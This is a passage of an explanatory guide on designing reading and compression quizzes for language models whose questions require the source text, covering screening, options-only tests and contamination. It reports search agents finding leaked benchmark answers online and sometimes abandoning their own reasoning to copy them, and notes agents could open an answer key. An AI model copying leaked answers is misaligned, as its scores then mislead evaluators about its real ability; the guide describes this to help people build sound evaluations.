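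An evaluator can use SPARK's filter, but not all of its criteria for a good question. SPARK's questions are supposed to be answerable without the paper, so they include the facts needed to work out the answer and average 378 tokens. A question in a reading test should make sense on its own but require the text to answer.

In the Ferryline quiz, small changes in wording affect whether a question is clear on its own and whether it reveals the answer. "When does eviction start and stop?" is too vague for a model that has not seen the article. "When does eviction start and stop in the Ferryline build cache?" identifies the subject without revealing the answer. "Why does Ferryline start eviction at 85 percent and stop at 70, instead of using one threshold?" is also clear on its own, but it contains the two numbers that the quiz was supposed to test.

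The writer should include the names, dates and places needed to identify the subject, and leave out any fact that earns credit in the answer key. Suzgun and colleagues stated the current date in each question (for example, "Today is February 10, 2026"), which helps a model identify the right event without revealing what happened.

### One model as writer and answerer

A model that wrote the quiz may still have an advantage when it answers in a fresh context without the answer key. It may process its own phrasing more easily, or pick out the same details in an article that it did when writing the questions. If it misread a sentence when it wrote the key, it may misread the sentence again and get credit for the mistake.

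This concern applies to the study by Suzgun and colleagues, who used BBC articles to test six commercial chatbots with web search enabled over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions from each of six BBC news services in different languages, 2,100 in total. The researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash because its questions were the most rigorous in their trials. It also took the quiz and came first with 95.6 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro with 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 90.4, GPT-5 with 85.0 and GPT-4o mini with 69.0.

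The researchers used BBC articles so that Gemini 3 Flash could not make up its own subject matter, and they rotated the position of the correct option so that preferring a particular letter would not help. They also gave every chatbot the same questions, but this does little to remove any advantage Gemini 3 Flash gets from the wording, since wording that suits it would still favor it when every chatbot gets the same questions.

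Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains, estimate any leftover advantage at roughly one percentage point among the top models, and warn against relying on gaps that small. The lead over Grok 4 was 0.6 points, or about 13 questions out of 2,100, so the study does not establish which of the two was better. GPT-5's deficit of more than ten points is much harder to explain by such an advantage.

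The researchers were stricter in a second experiment, which tested whether the chatbots would notice false details planted in the questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote those questions too, but the researchers left it out of the comparison. They kept Gemini 3 Pro, which comes from the same developer and may share some of its tendencies.

As with OKBench, telling the writer to ask about details from the article did not remove the need for a no-text test. With search off, the chatbots still answered 51 to 61 percent of the US and Canada questions correctly, compared with 89 to 97 percent with search and 20 percent for guessing.

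An evaluator who wants to rank models can leave the model that wrote the quiz out of the ranking, or have each model write an equal share of the questions. The second option also lets the evaluator measure any advantage models have on their own questions. If model A leads model B by three points on A's questions but trails by one point on B's, the four-point swing suggests such an advantage.

The overlap matters less in a compression test, which compares the same model's scores on the original and shortened texts. An advantage from familiar wording should raise both scores, so most of it cancels out. Shared misreadings can still put errors in the answer key, so a different model or a person should check a sample of it.

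Grading raises the same issue when answers are free text. Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's quiz without answer options and had three models from different companies grade it. All three graders agreed on 805 of 850 answers. The chatbots averaged 70 to 71 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent on the multiple-choice version, and their ranking did not change. SPARK uses separate models from three developers to write the questions, answer them and check the results.

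### Models that can search, open files or remember

A new session starts with an empty context, but many systems can reach information outside that context. An agent working in the folder where the evaluator saved the quiz may open the answer key. Some chatbots save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so notes from the quiz-writing session can appear in a new session. The evaluator can avoid both problems by running the answering model in an empty workspace with stored memory turned off.

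Web search is unnecessary when the evaluator supplies the text, so it is simplest to turn it off. Search is harder to handle when it is part of what the test measures, because the questions and answers may be online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the AI company Scale measured how often search agents find them. They ran three of Perplexity's agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult expert questions; SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source was a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The table gives the percentage of questions flagged.

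| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36 | 3.44 | 3.36 |
| SimpleQA | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| GPQA | 2.34 | 1.90 | 4.15 |

In some logs, an agent replaced its own answer with the published one after comparing the two. On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the others. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, which is much better evidence than the original gap that the copies had helped.

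A 15-point drop on 3.4 percent of the questions changes the total score by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences matter on HLE, and mention that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that order, though it could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

The true effect may be larger, because the check covered only one site and recognized copies only by their addresses. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell when the researchers limited the agents to pages from before each test's release. The newer pages may have included copies or discussions of the questions, but they may also have included legitimate information. The rates also depend on the search tool. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

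Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on a wider range of sites. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical tests and had another model judge whether the pages it opened gave away the answers. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, but to only about 1 percent of those in the newer MedXpertQA. On one question from a third test, MedQA, it found the answer on the study-help site Chegg, abandoned its own line of reasoning and used that answer instead.

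On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 19 percent just before the agent found a published answer to 79 percent just after. This exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet offered an answer. They estimate that leaks raise whole-test scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on a set of 149 HLE questions. But they detected a published answer for only three of those questions, which could add at most two points.

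A system can find many published answers without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without, so the leaks probably added no more than about two points. The 99 percent is still poor evidence of research skill, because the system had opened pages containing most of the answers.

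Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78 percent. The same thing can happen in a reading test whose source texts are online, because an answering model with search on may find and read the article during the no-text test.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory (2026)* describes an experiment that can reveal copying, in which the evaluator gives an agent the correct answer in one condition and a comparable wrong answer in another, then checks which way the score moves. An agent that answers 85 percent after seeing a page with that correct figure may have worked it out itself, but if it answers 80 percent after seeing a page that gives 80, it is probably copying.

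To prevent leaks, Han and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, because blocking one site leaves the rest of the web open. The evaluator can filter the sources an agent may use, search the retrieved pages for the wording of the questions, and publish the logs so others can check them. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards (2026)* proposes keeping a record for each version of a system that lists what each possible kind of leak would require, any evidence of a leak, and what remains unknown. Such a record is useful for commercial agents, which often show only their final answers and the web addresses they visited.

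A fixed collection of documents gives the evaluator more control, because every agent searches the same documents and the evaluator can make sure in advance that none of them contains the quiz. *BrowseComp-Plus (2026)* replaces the live web in the BrowseComp test with a collection that people have checked. GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions with a basic keyword search tool and 70.1 percent with a better one, so the test can still measure how much good search contributes.

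## Checking whether the questions reveal their own answers

A quiz can reveal its own answers even when the source text is invented and the answering model starts in a fresh context. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how large this effect can be, using 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta.

Each model wrote four-option questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects, including physics, law and religion. Half were direct questions, where the model invented a concept and immediately wrote a question about it. For the other half, the model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about an invented concept, then a question that the paragraph answered. Each model wrote 20 questions of each kind per subject, for a total of 8,840 across all models. The researchers shuffled the options and had the models answer in new sessions, without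 the paragraphs.

The models averaged 54 percent on the direct questions and 86 percent on the questions from paragraphs they had never seen, though random guessing would score 25 percent and no model could have learned facts about concepts that did not exist. Some pairs of question writer and answering model reached 96 percent.

These rates leave out questions that a model refused to answer. Refusals were common on the direct questions, where Claude 3 Opus answered only 44 percent. On the paragraph questions, it answered 87 percent and the other models answered nearly all, so refusals do little to explain the 86 percent.

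The paragraph questions are closer to a reading test, because they were produced by the same steps an evaluator follows when having a model invent an article and write a quiz about it. If a model scored 95 percent with the paragraphs, that would be only nine points higher than its score without them. A question writer from another company would not have helped much either, because models tended to do best on direct questions from their own family, but this advantage largely disappeared on the paragraph questions.

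### What gave the answers away

Zhou and colleagues looked for simple clues to the right answer. For most question writers, the right option was the longest of the four in more than half of the paragraph questions, probably because writers add detail to make the right answer exactly true. On the direct questions, the right option was only slightly more likely than the others to be the longest. Always choosing the longest option would beat chance on the paragraph questions but score well below 86 percent.

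Some newer models also tend to choose long options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports this bias in models that answer questions about images, across datasets and model sizes. An evaluator can check for it by lengthening one wrong option without adding useful information, a method from *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025). In a question about the capital of France, for example, "Berlin" becomes "Berlin, known for its vibrant culture and historical landmarks". If the model chooses Berlin more often after the change, length is affecting its answers.

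The right option might also have been the least surprising one. To test this, Zhou and colleagues used four open models to calculate each option's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. Choosing the option with the lowest perplexity gave the right answer to about a third of the direct questions and roughly half of the paragraph questions.

Option order also affected scores. When the researchers kept the options in the question writer's original order, scores generally rose, by as much as 10 points when a model answered its own direct questions. This is a good reason to shuffle the options, but it cannot explain the main result, because the main experiment did shuffle them.

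Three of the researchers also guessed the answers to 340 questions. They scored far below the models, although they too did better on the paragraph questions. They noticed several clues. One question was about a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", and only the right option mentioned it. Another asked how to reduce correlations in entangled quantum systems, which made "quantum entanglement dampening" a strong candidate. Three AI researchers are a small sample, and experts in accounting or religion might have guessed better in those subjects.

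Zhou and colleagues concluded that none of these clues was enough to explain the scores. But they mostly tested the clues one at a time, and a model that combines length, plausibility and shared wording could do better than any single rule. They suspect the models' training data is the underlying cause. Most of the older models they tried, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or just above chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well even in their base versions, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

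When a model wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were slightly easier for other models to guess. Longer questions were also easier to guess, but the researchers note that this is only a correlation, so shortening a question might not make it harder.

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no published repeat of the experiment with newer ones, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) gives some evidence that models still make things up in similar ways, though it is indirect because inventing the same name is very different from answering a quiz about it. The paper examines references to nonexistent code in Rust programs written by models. More than one model had invented the same item in 55 percent of cases involving modules, but in only 25 percent of those involving other kinds of code.

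### Explanations are easier to guess than stories

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had the models write short stories and ask about a detail. The models scored 58 percent when they couldn't see the stories, compared with 54 percent on questions written without first writing a story. Both figures are more than twice the chance score, but 58 percent is far below the 86 percent for textbook paragraphs. An explanation has to make sense, which narrows down the plausible answers, whereas a locket in a story can hold map coordinates, a photograph, a code or an apology.

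Tests with people show a similar difference. In *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension*, Liang (2019) gave English reading questions to 343 secondary school students in Guangzhou, China, with and without the passages. Questions about stories depended on the passage more than questions about explanatory texts did. Liang also describes an experiment by Sparfeldt and colleagues in which fourth graders answered questions without the texts. The children did no better than chance on two stories but beat chance on an informational text.

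In Liang's study, questions about stated facts depended on the passage more than questions that required an inference did. Questions about the main idea or the meaning of a word depended on it least.

In a technical article like the one about Ferryline, numbers, names and dates are therefore harder to guess than the reasons behind a design. An evaluator should still ask about some of the reasons, because a quiz only on details would not show whether a model followed the argument.

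### Removing the question as well as the text

An options-only test removes the question as well as the source text, so a score above chance means the options contain clues to the answer. Running it alongside the ordinary no-text test helps the evaluator decide what to repair.

Suppose a model scores 45 percent on a four-option quiz from the options alone, 60 percent with the questions added, and 95 percent with the source text. The options raise the score 20 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the evaluator should rewrite them. The next 15 points come from the wording of the questions or from prior knowledge, and new options may not remove them. This split is approximate, because a model may answer the same item in different ways in the two tests without the source text.

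Sparfeldt and colleagues ran both tests on the 764 children in their study, and the children never beat chance when they saw only the options. Language models do much better. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the options from ARC (a school science test), MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer. The largest gain over that baseline was 33 points, for Llama 2, which scored 58.5 percent on HellaSwag.

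The researchers then examined three possible explanations for the scores. One was that the models had memorized the items. To test this, they asked the models for the letter of the correct option after filling all four options with the right answer, leaving them blank, or removing them. Only a model that remembered the original item could know the letter. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely, so memory of the exact items probably does not explain the scores. The test would miss a model that remembered the answer but not its letter.

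Some options may also look right on their own. To test this, the researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false, and converted the judgments into a score comparable with the ordinary one. For example, a model that called two options true, including the correct one, got half a point. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they were comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with separate options. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal which is which. The researchers recommend producing all the options the same way.

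Finally, a model might work out the missing question from the options. When the researchers asked the models to guess the question and then answer it, the models scored about as well as they did from the options alone. For Llama 2 on ARC, the researchers looked at 43 cases in which the model chose the right option and guessed a question that one of the options answered. In 42 percent of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

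### Whether inferring the question counts as cheating

That result started a debate about what an options-only score means. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a high score does not always mean the question is bad. They gave 12 newer models only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three tests, and had the models answer with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

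The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model produces before answering) from three models on ARC. In some traces, the models relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83 percent of the time if it then answered correctly and 9 percent of the time if it answered incorrectly. A trace does not necessarily show how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed several consistency checks.

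BenchMarker, a 2026 toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, applies this argument by having three models answer each item from the options alone and guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83 percent of the items from the options, but the toolkit reported shortcuts in only 6 percent. Removing the reported items from 12 tests did not change the ranking of ten models.

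The TruthfulQA figure, though low, may still overstate how often a model infers the question from the options. Nearly half of that test is online, so a model may recognize the options and remember the question. Judging whether two questions match is also imperfect, as the best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time.

The argument is still persuasive for a test of knowledge. In BenchMarker's soda can example, a model that infers that the question must be about recycling has used knowledge the question was meant to test. But the same success is a problem in a reading test, because the model didn't need the source text.

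An evaluator of reading or compression should therefore still treat an item as flawed when the model inferred the question. BenchMarker's distinction still helps in choosing a repair. If the model picked the only drink among the options, changing the options may fix the item. If it worked out the question and already knew the answer, the evaluator needs to ask about a different fact.

### One question at a time or the whole set

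Questions about the same text can also reveal one another's answers. Powers and Wilson studied this in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993). They gave college-bound students with strong verbal skills questions like those planned for the 1994 version of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, but withheld the passages. The students then completed a questionnaire about how they had chosen their answers.

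Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that 350 students who answered questions without seeing the passages scored above chance but below 10,000 others who had read them. The gap reached 21 percentage points on some questions. This may understate how much the passages helped, because Powers and Wilson had chosen able students for the group without passages. Those students most often said that they chose answers that fit the other questions, and that they used the whole set of questions to work out the missing passage's main theme. These strategies were also more likely than the others to lead to right answers.

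An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Liang reports that in 1991 Katz and colleagues gave 126 undergraduates main-idea questions from the SAT, again without the passages. In one condition, they scattered related questions among others to make it harder to combine clues. Students still scored above chance, and scattering the questions did not lower their overall scores.

*Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (Freedle and Kostin, 1996) found instead that students guessed more answers correctly when they saw more questions about the same missing passage. The two findings may be compatible. *An Improved Measure of Reading Skill* (Sorrells and Britton) cites work by Katz and colleagues that found such clues in 25 percent of SAT questions. If only a quarter of the questions benefit, the effect on the average score could be too small for an experiment with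 126 students to detect. The 1991 experiment also covered only main-idea questions, whose options may suggest the theme without help from other questions.

Freedle and Kostin defend the SAT much as Balepur, Desai and Rudinger defend options-only success, arguing that looking for a coherent theme is part of reading, whether or not the passage is there. Katz's group disagreed. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and concludes that the task largely measures something other than reading comprehension. This disagreement matters little to an evaluator who wants to know whether a summary preserved a fact, because a theme reconstructed from the questions is not evidence of what the summary contains.

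Scattering the questions is unlikely to help with language models, since a model given the whole quiz in one prompt can use all of it in any order. Asking each question in a separate session removes any clues the other questions contain. When the SAT went from paper to digital, it also went from asking several questions about each longer passage to asking one about each short passage, according to College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*

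Separate sessions are still the better default. If cost or an existing test format requires presenting all the questions at once, the no-text test should present them all at once too. Otherwise, a question could pass the no-text test when asked alone but become easy in the scored run because other questions reveal its answer, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the improvement to reading the text.

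Running the no-text test both ways also helps find the leaks. Suppose a model without the Ferryline article answers three of the 24 questions correctly when it gets them one at a time, and nine when it gets them together. Other questions probably revealed some of the six extra answers. The evaluator can then look for wording such as "revision-retention policy", which appears in one question and answers another. The extra run takes little compute because the prompts don't include the article.

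### Repairing a question

Suppose an evaluator turns part of the Ferryline quiz into multiple choice and writes this item:

Why does the Ferryline build cache stop eviction at a lower threshold than the one that starts it?

- A. To save electricity
- B. To confuse attackers
- C. To keep eviction from running continuously, as it might if each new file pushed the cache back over a single threshold
- D. To please users

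A model could choose C without the question, because it is by far the longest option and the only one about eviction. The evaluator can even out the options by giving them the same form, similar lengths and equally technical subjects:

- A. To keep large files from filling the cache
- B. To keep recent files from being deleted
- C. To keep eviction from running continuously
- D. To keep two clients from writing at once

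The options now reveal much less on their own, but the question still reveals the answer to anyone who knows why engineers use two thresholds. To make the item depend on the article, the evaluator can ask at what percentages of capacity eviction starts and stops, and offer these options:

- A. 85 and 70
- B. 85 and 60
- C. 90 and 70
- D. 90 and 60

Each number appears twice across the options, so no pair stands out. If the wrong options were 85 and 60, 90 and 70, and 80 and 65, a careful guesser could choose 85 and 70 because it would be the only pair whose numbers both appear in other options.

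Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a smaller repair. One item asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and was wrong. The new item still has an odd one out, but it is no longer the right answer.

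Repairs can add new faults, especially when a model writes the options. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker to estimate that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7 percent in MMLU to 17 percent in MMLU-Pro, and that the share with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10 to 22 percent. For example, one question asked about the change in an element's atomic number. The answer was "zero", and a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. When the researchers asked three models to correct writing errors in TruthfulQA, the models introduced new errors in 56 to 68 percent of the questions. A person should therefore check each repaired question against the source text, and the evaluator should rerun the options-only and no-text tests on it.

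Making the question free-response removes all the clues in the options. On the news quiz OKBench, GPT-4o without the articles did much worse when it had no options to choose from, though stricter scoring may explain part of the drop. The original Ferryline question is free-response and asks for the percentages and the reason for the gap, so a model without the article has to come up with 85 and 70 itself.

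Free response does not help if the question contains the answer, another question in the same session reveals it, or the model already knows it. Liang describes a study by Charland and colleagues in which 39 undergraduates took three reading tests without the passages and beat chance on both the open-ended and the multiple-choice questions. In the Ferryline question, the reason is still easier to guess than the percentages, so the evaluator should score the two parts separately.

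## Running the no-text test and removing questions or articles

Careful wording and even options leave fewer questions that a model can answer without the source text, but the evaluator still has to find out which ones remain. Screening does this in five steps:

1. Ask each question with the full source text, in a fresh context, and drop it if the text does not support the expected answer.
2. Ask the remaining questions without the source text, again in fresh contexts.
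3. Grade both sets of answers by the same rule.
4. Apply a removal rule chosen in advance.
5. Report how many questions each step removed, and why.

### Confirming that the text contains the answer

The full-text check comes first because the no-text test doesn't catch faulty questions. A question that nobody can answer will pass, since no model will answer it from memory. If a quiz has 100 questions, of which ten are faulty and 40 others are answerable without the text, removing only the 40 raises the share of faulty questions from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

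In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found many faulty questions this way. They had GPT-4o invent 15 series of news events, write articles about them, and write multiple-choice questions that each required at least two specific facts. GPT-4o then had to answer each question from those facts alone. It failed on 362 of 1,201 multi-hop questions, which link two facts through a shared person or organization, and on 564 of 1,438 questions about the time between two events. In 91 percent of the failures it judged the facts insufficient, and in the rest it chose a wrong answer.

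GPT-4o checked its own questions, so it could have made the same mistake twice. But when people answered 150 of the remaining questions, their majority answer matched the key on all but one.

A model is a poor judge of answerability when the questions are very hard. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests whether AI systems can follow long case files in which later evidence overturns earlier conclusions. The best system working from the case files answered only 22.4 percent of the questions correctly, so removing the questions a model missed with the full text would have deleted most of the test. Arya instead had a program generate the facts and compute the answers before a language model turned the facts into prose. People then checked 200 questions, and their majority judgment agreed with the answer key on 86.3 percent.

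In a compression test, the model that answers the questions should also do the check, however hard the questions are. Otherwise, questions it can't answer even from the original article would count against the compression.

### Asking without the text

The evaluator first has to choose the screening models. *Beyond Context Length* (2026), which assembles a test from existing long-document tests, uses one model and excludes the questions that model answers correctly without the context. Using one model takes the least compute, but it catches only what that model knows. The answering model should be among the screening models because its prior knowledge can distort the score.

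*XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on professional documents of up to 2,303 pages, has a model judge whether someone could infer the answer from world knowledge or the question's wording. This filter caused the most rejections. But a model may misjudge what it or another model could answer, so asking a model to answer without the document gives more direct evidence.

In the scored run, evaluators often tell the model to use only the supplied text. If the no-text test kept that instruction, a model that followed it would refuse to answer, and the question would stay in the quiz even if the model knew the answer. *Learning to Learn from Context* therefore tells the model to answer as well as it can from memory.

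The prompt should also identify the subject if the question does not. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 103 novels, such as "How many children does Dr. Holmes have?" They gave the screening models the novel's title, *Mrs. Dalloway*. Without it, even a model that knew the book might not have known which Dr. Holmes the question meant.

Another choice is whether the model may abstain. For the news quiz OKBench, Li and colleagues asked for "the most accurate answer", which encourages a guess. Arya told the models to abstain unless they could determine the answer with confidence. Allowing abstention reduces the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses, but it also keeps questions that a model could probably answer without the text.

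The scoring can reward guesses that such an instruction rules out. On RECON's single-answer questions, which have six options, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.2 and abstaining earns 0. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), or 1.2*p* − 0.2. This is positive whenever *p* is above one in six, so a model that can rule out even one option gains on average by guessing. A model that is 40 percent sure would expect to earn 0.28 points by answering, although under the instruction it should abstain.

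It makes sense for the no-text test to follow the same answering rules as the scored run. If the scored run requires an answer, the model will guess from prior knowledge, so the no-text test should require an answer too.

Repeating the no-text test finds more questions that models can answer from prior knowledge. Du and colleagues removed every question that any of four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered correctly without the novel. When they put the remaining 1,124 questions to the models again with the same prompt, GPT-4.1 got 4.4 percent right, DeepSeek-R1 7.3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.4 percent. For Gemini, that is about 117 questions that the first attempt missed. The evaluation used a temperature of zero, which reduces random variation between answers, so one attempt is not enough even at that setting.

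OpenAI's o1, which was not used for screening, had the highest score at 11.7 percent. This was only slightly above Gemini's score, so the choice of screening models probably doesn't explain most of the remaining correct answers. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, so the removal threshold has to account for the number of attempts.

Reasoning effort can also matter. On the surviving SagaScale questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 percent without step-by-step reasoning and 10.0 percent with it, possibly because the screening ran Opus without reasoning and so removed the questions it could answer that way. Reasoning made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4 (6.2 percent without it, 6.4 percent with it), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with it. It is safest to give the screening models at least as much reasoning as the answering model will have in the scored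 run.

### Grading both answers by the same rule

If the grader is stricter in the no-text test than in the scored run, a model can know an answer well enough to earn credit later but not well enough to trigger removal. Using the same answer key and grading instructions in both prevents this, but a strict grading rule can still hide partial knowledge.

The grader in GACC-Bench, the compression test by Liu and colleagues, marks an answer correct only if it contains everything the question asks for and has no material error. A model that knows why Ferryline uses two eviction thresholds, but not the percentages, therefore fails the no-text test, and the question stays in the quiz. If a compressed article then keeps the percentages but loses the reason, the model can take the percentages from the article, supply the reason from memory and get full credit. This is another reason to treat the two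 parts separately, so that the evaluator can remove only the part that asks why.

A graded scale shows partial knowledge, but the evaluator has to choose a cutoff. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, grades open-ended answers from 1 to 5 and drops a question if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both score above 3.0 without the supporting material.

### Choosing a rule for several models

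With several screening models, the evaluator can remove a question if any of them answers it correctly, if most do, or if all do. Suppose three models take a 100-question quiz without the text. All three correctly answer the same six questions, exactly two of them correctly answer another five, and only one correctly answers another 14. The evaluator would remove 25 questions under the "any" rule, 11 under the "most" rule, and six under the "all" rule.

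HeurekaBench uses the most lenient rule, removing a question only if both of its models succeed. Arya used a majority rule for RECON, which has 1,604 questions about 24 invented criminal, medical and financial cases. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried every question without the case file, and Arya removed any question that at least two models got right. Abstentions and wrong answers counted as failures. If a model's output was unreadable, the program retried up to three times and then recorded an abstention.

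The filter removed 190 questions, or 11.8 percent, and left 1,414. Since the cases are invented, the models must have guessed or inferred these answers instead of remembering a case. Most of the formats make blind guessing hard. Only 392 of the original questions ask for a single option, and the rest ask for several options, a whole number, an ordering or a written answer.

Two of the three models came from OpenAI, so they could form a majority without Gemini. A question that both OpenAI models could answer was removed even if Gemini failed it. A question that only Gemini could answer stayed in, which is the more serious problem for an evaluator testing Gemini.

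Du and colleagues applied the strictest rule to questions about novels with Wikipedia pages, which the models were likely to know. They kept 1,124 of 11,584 questions, just under 10 percent. They also filtered for errors and for questions that few people would ask, but the no-text test accounted for most of the removals. RECON lost far fewer questions, but its texts were invented, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the stricter rule.

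When the aim is to measure how much of a text survived compression, the safest rule is to remove a question if any model answers it without the text. This rule also discards the most questions, so the evaluator should write many more than the final quiz needs.

### Requiring a gap between the two scores

*Learning to Learn from Context* compares a model's performance with and without the document. Its pipeline builds training data, not a test, but the check would work for either. A model answers each question both ways, and a second model grades the answers against a checklist of at least seven items. The pipeline keeps a sample only if it meets three conditions:

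- the answer with the document satisfies at least 60 percent of the checklist
- the answer without it satisfies at most 30 percent
- the difference is at least 40 percentage points

The third condition matters only when the score with the document is below 70 percent. For example, a sample that scores 65 percent with the document and 30 percent without it meets the first two conditions but fails the third because the difference is 35 points.

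The limit without the document is 30 percent, not zero, because some checklist items concern the answer's format or tone, which a model can get right without knowing the facts. At least five items must cite specific values from the document. In a seven-item checklist with five such items, a model that satisfies only the other two scores 29 percent and stays under the limit. If it also knows one of the values, it scores 43 percent and the sample fails. On a longer checklist with more format items, the same limit could let more or less prior knowledge go undetected, so an evaluator should leave format and tone items out of the comparison.

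For the 32.5 percent of samples that failed, the pipeline told the question writer why, had it write a new question and checklist, and tested those once more.

To test whether the check helped, the AllSpark Team trained two models in the same way, one on 3,000 samples that had passed the check and the other on 3,000 samples from the pool before the check. On CL-bench, which tests learning from long documents, the first model solved 19.17 percent of the tasks and the second solved 17.75 percent. Without this training, the model had solved 13.7 percent.

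The gain from screening was therefore 1.42 points, or about 27 of CL-bench's 1,899 tasks. With only one model trained on each set, some of that gain could be chance. The check also removes samples that the model answered badly with the document, so the gain might come from better training answers rather than from questions that depend more on the text.

Du and colleagues suggest that screening once with one model may be enough for training data. But in a test, each question the screening misses raises the score of a model that can answer it from prior knowledge.

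### Leaving out part of the text

A no-text test can miss questions that need only part of their intended text. Glockner and colleagues found this problem in NeoQA's time-span questions. They had told GPT-4o to clarify vague dates, such as by stating that "early June" meant June 1, but it sometimes included the dates that readers were supposed to look up. One question said that a six-month data collection period began on March 1, 2027, and that field tests would start on October 1. It then asked how long after the end of data collection the tests would start. The answer, about a month, can be worked out from the question alone.

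The researchers therefore gave GPT-4o each time-span question again with incomplete evidence and discarded any it still answered correctly. This removed 196 of the remaining 874 questions. GPT-4o answered 27 of them with no evidence and the other 169 with one required piece missing. An ordinary no-text test would probably have caught only the 27.

Such questions are a particular problem in a compression test. If a question is supposed to depend on two dates but gives one of them, a summary can omit that date without lowering the score.

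Glockner and colleagues did not apply this second filter to the multi-hop questions. When they later gave GPT-4 Turbo a random sample of questions with four options and no articles, it correctly answered 53.6 percent of the multi-hop questions and 24.4 percent of the time-span questions, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The filter may explain part of the difference, though exact lengths of time are also harder to guess than events in a plausible news story. The researchers found no obvious clues in the questions and suspect that one model can predict what another makes up, much as Zhou and colleagues found with made-up academic concepts.

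A model can also answer some multi-hop questions when the evidence is missing a link. One NeoQA question asks what the author of an investigative piece questioned about an ethical certification program. One article identifies the author as Selvia Renek, and another reports her doubts about the program. A model that sees only the second article can guess that she is the author. When the evidence lacked only a link of this kind, 70 to 91 percent of the errors by seven tested models were answers given as if nothing were missing.

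NeoQA handles this in the scoring by including versions of the questions with evidence removed, for which the correct choice is "unanswerable". Qwen2.5 32B, the best model overall, made that choice in only 41.7 percent of the multi-hop cases. An evaluator who wants a simpler quiz can instead ask who wrote the piece and what Renek questioned as two separate questions.

For this check, the question writer must record which passages each answer needs. Leaving out one passage at a time is usually enough, because a model that can answer with two passages missing can normally answer with one missing. A question that needs five passages then takes five extra runs, instead of the 31 needed to test every incomplete combination, including no passages.

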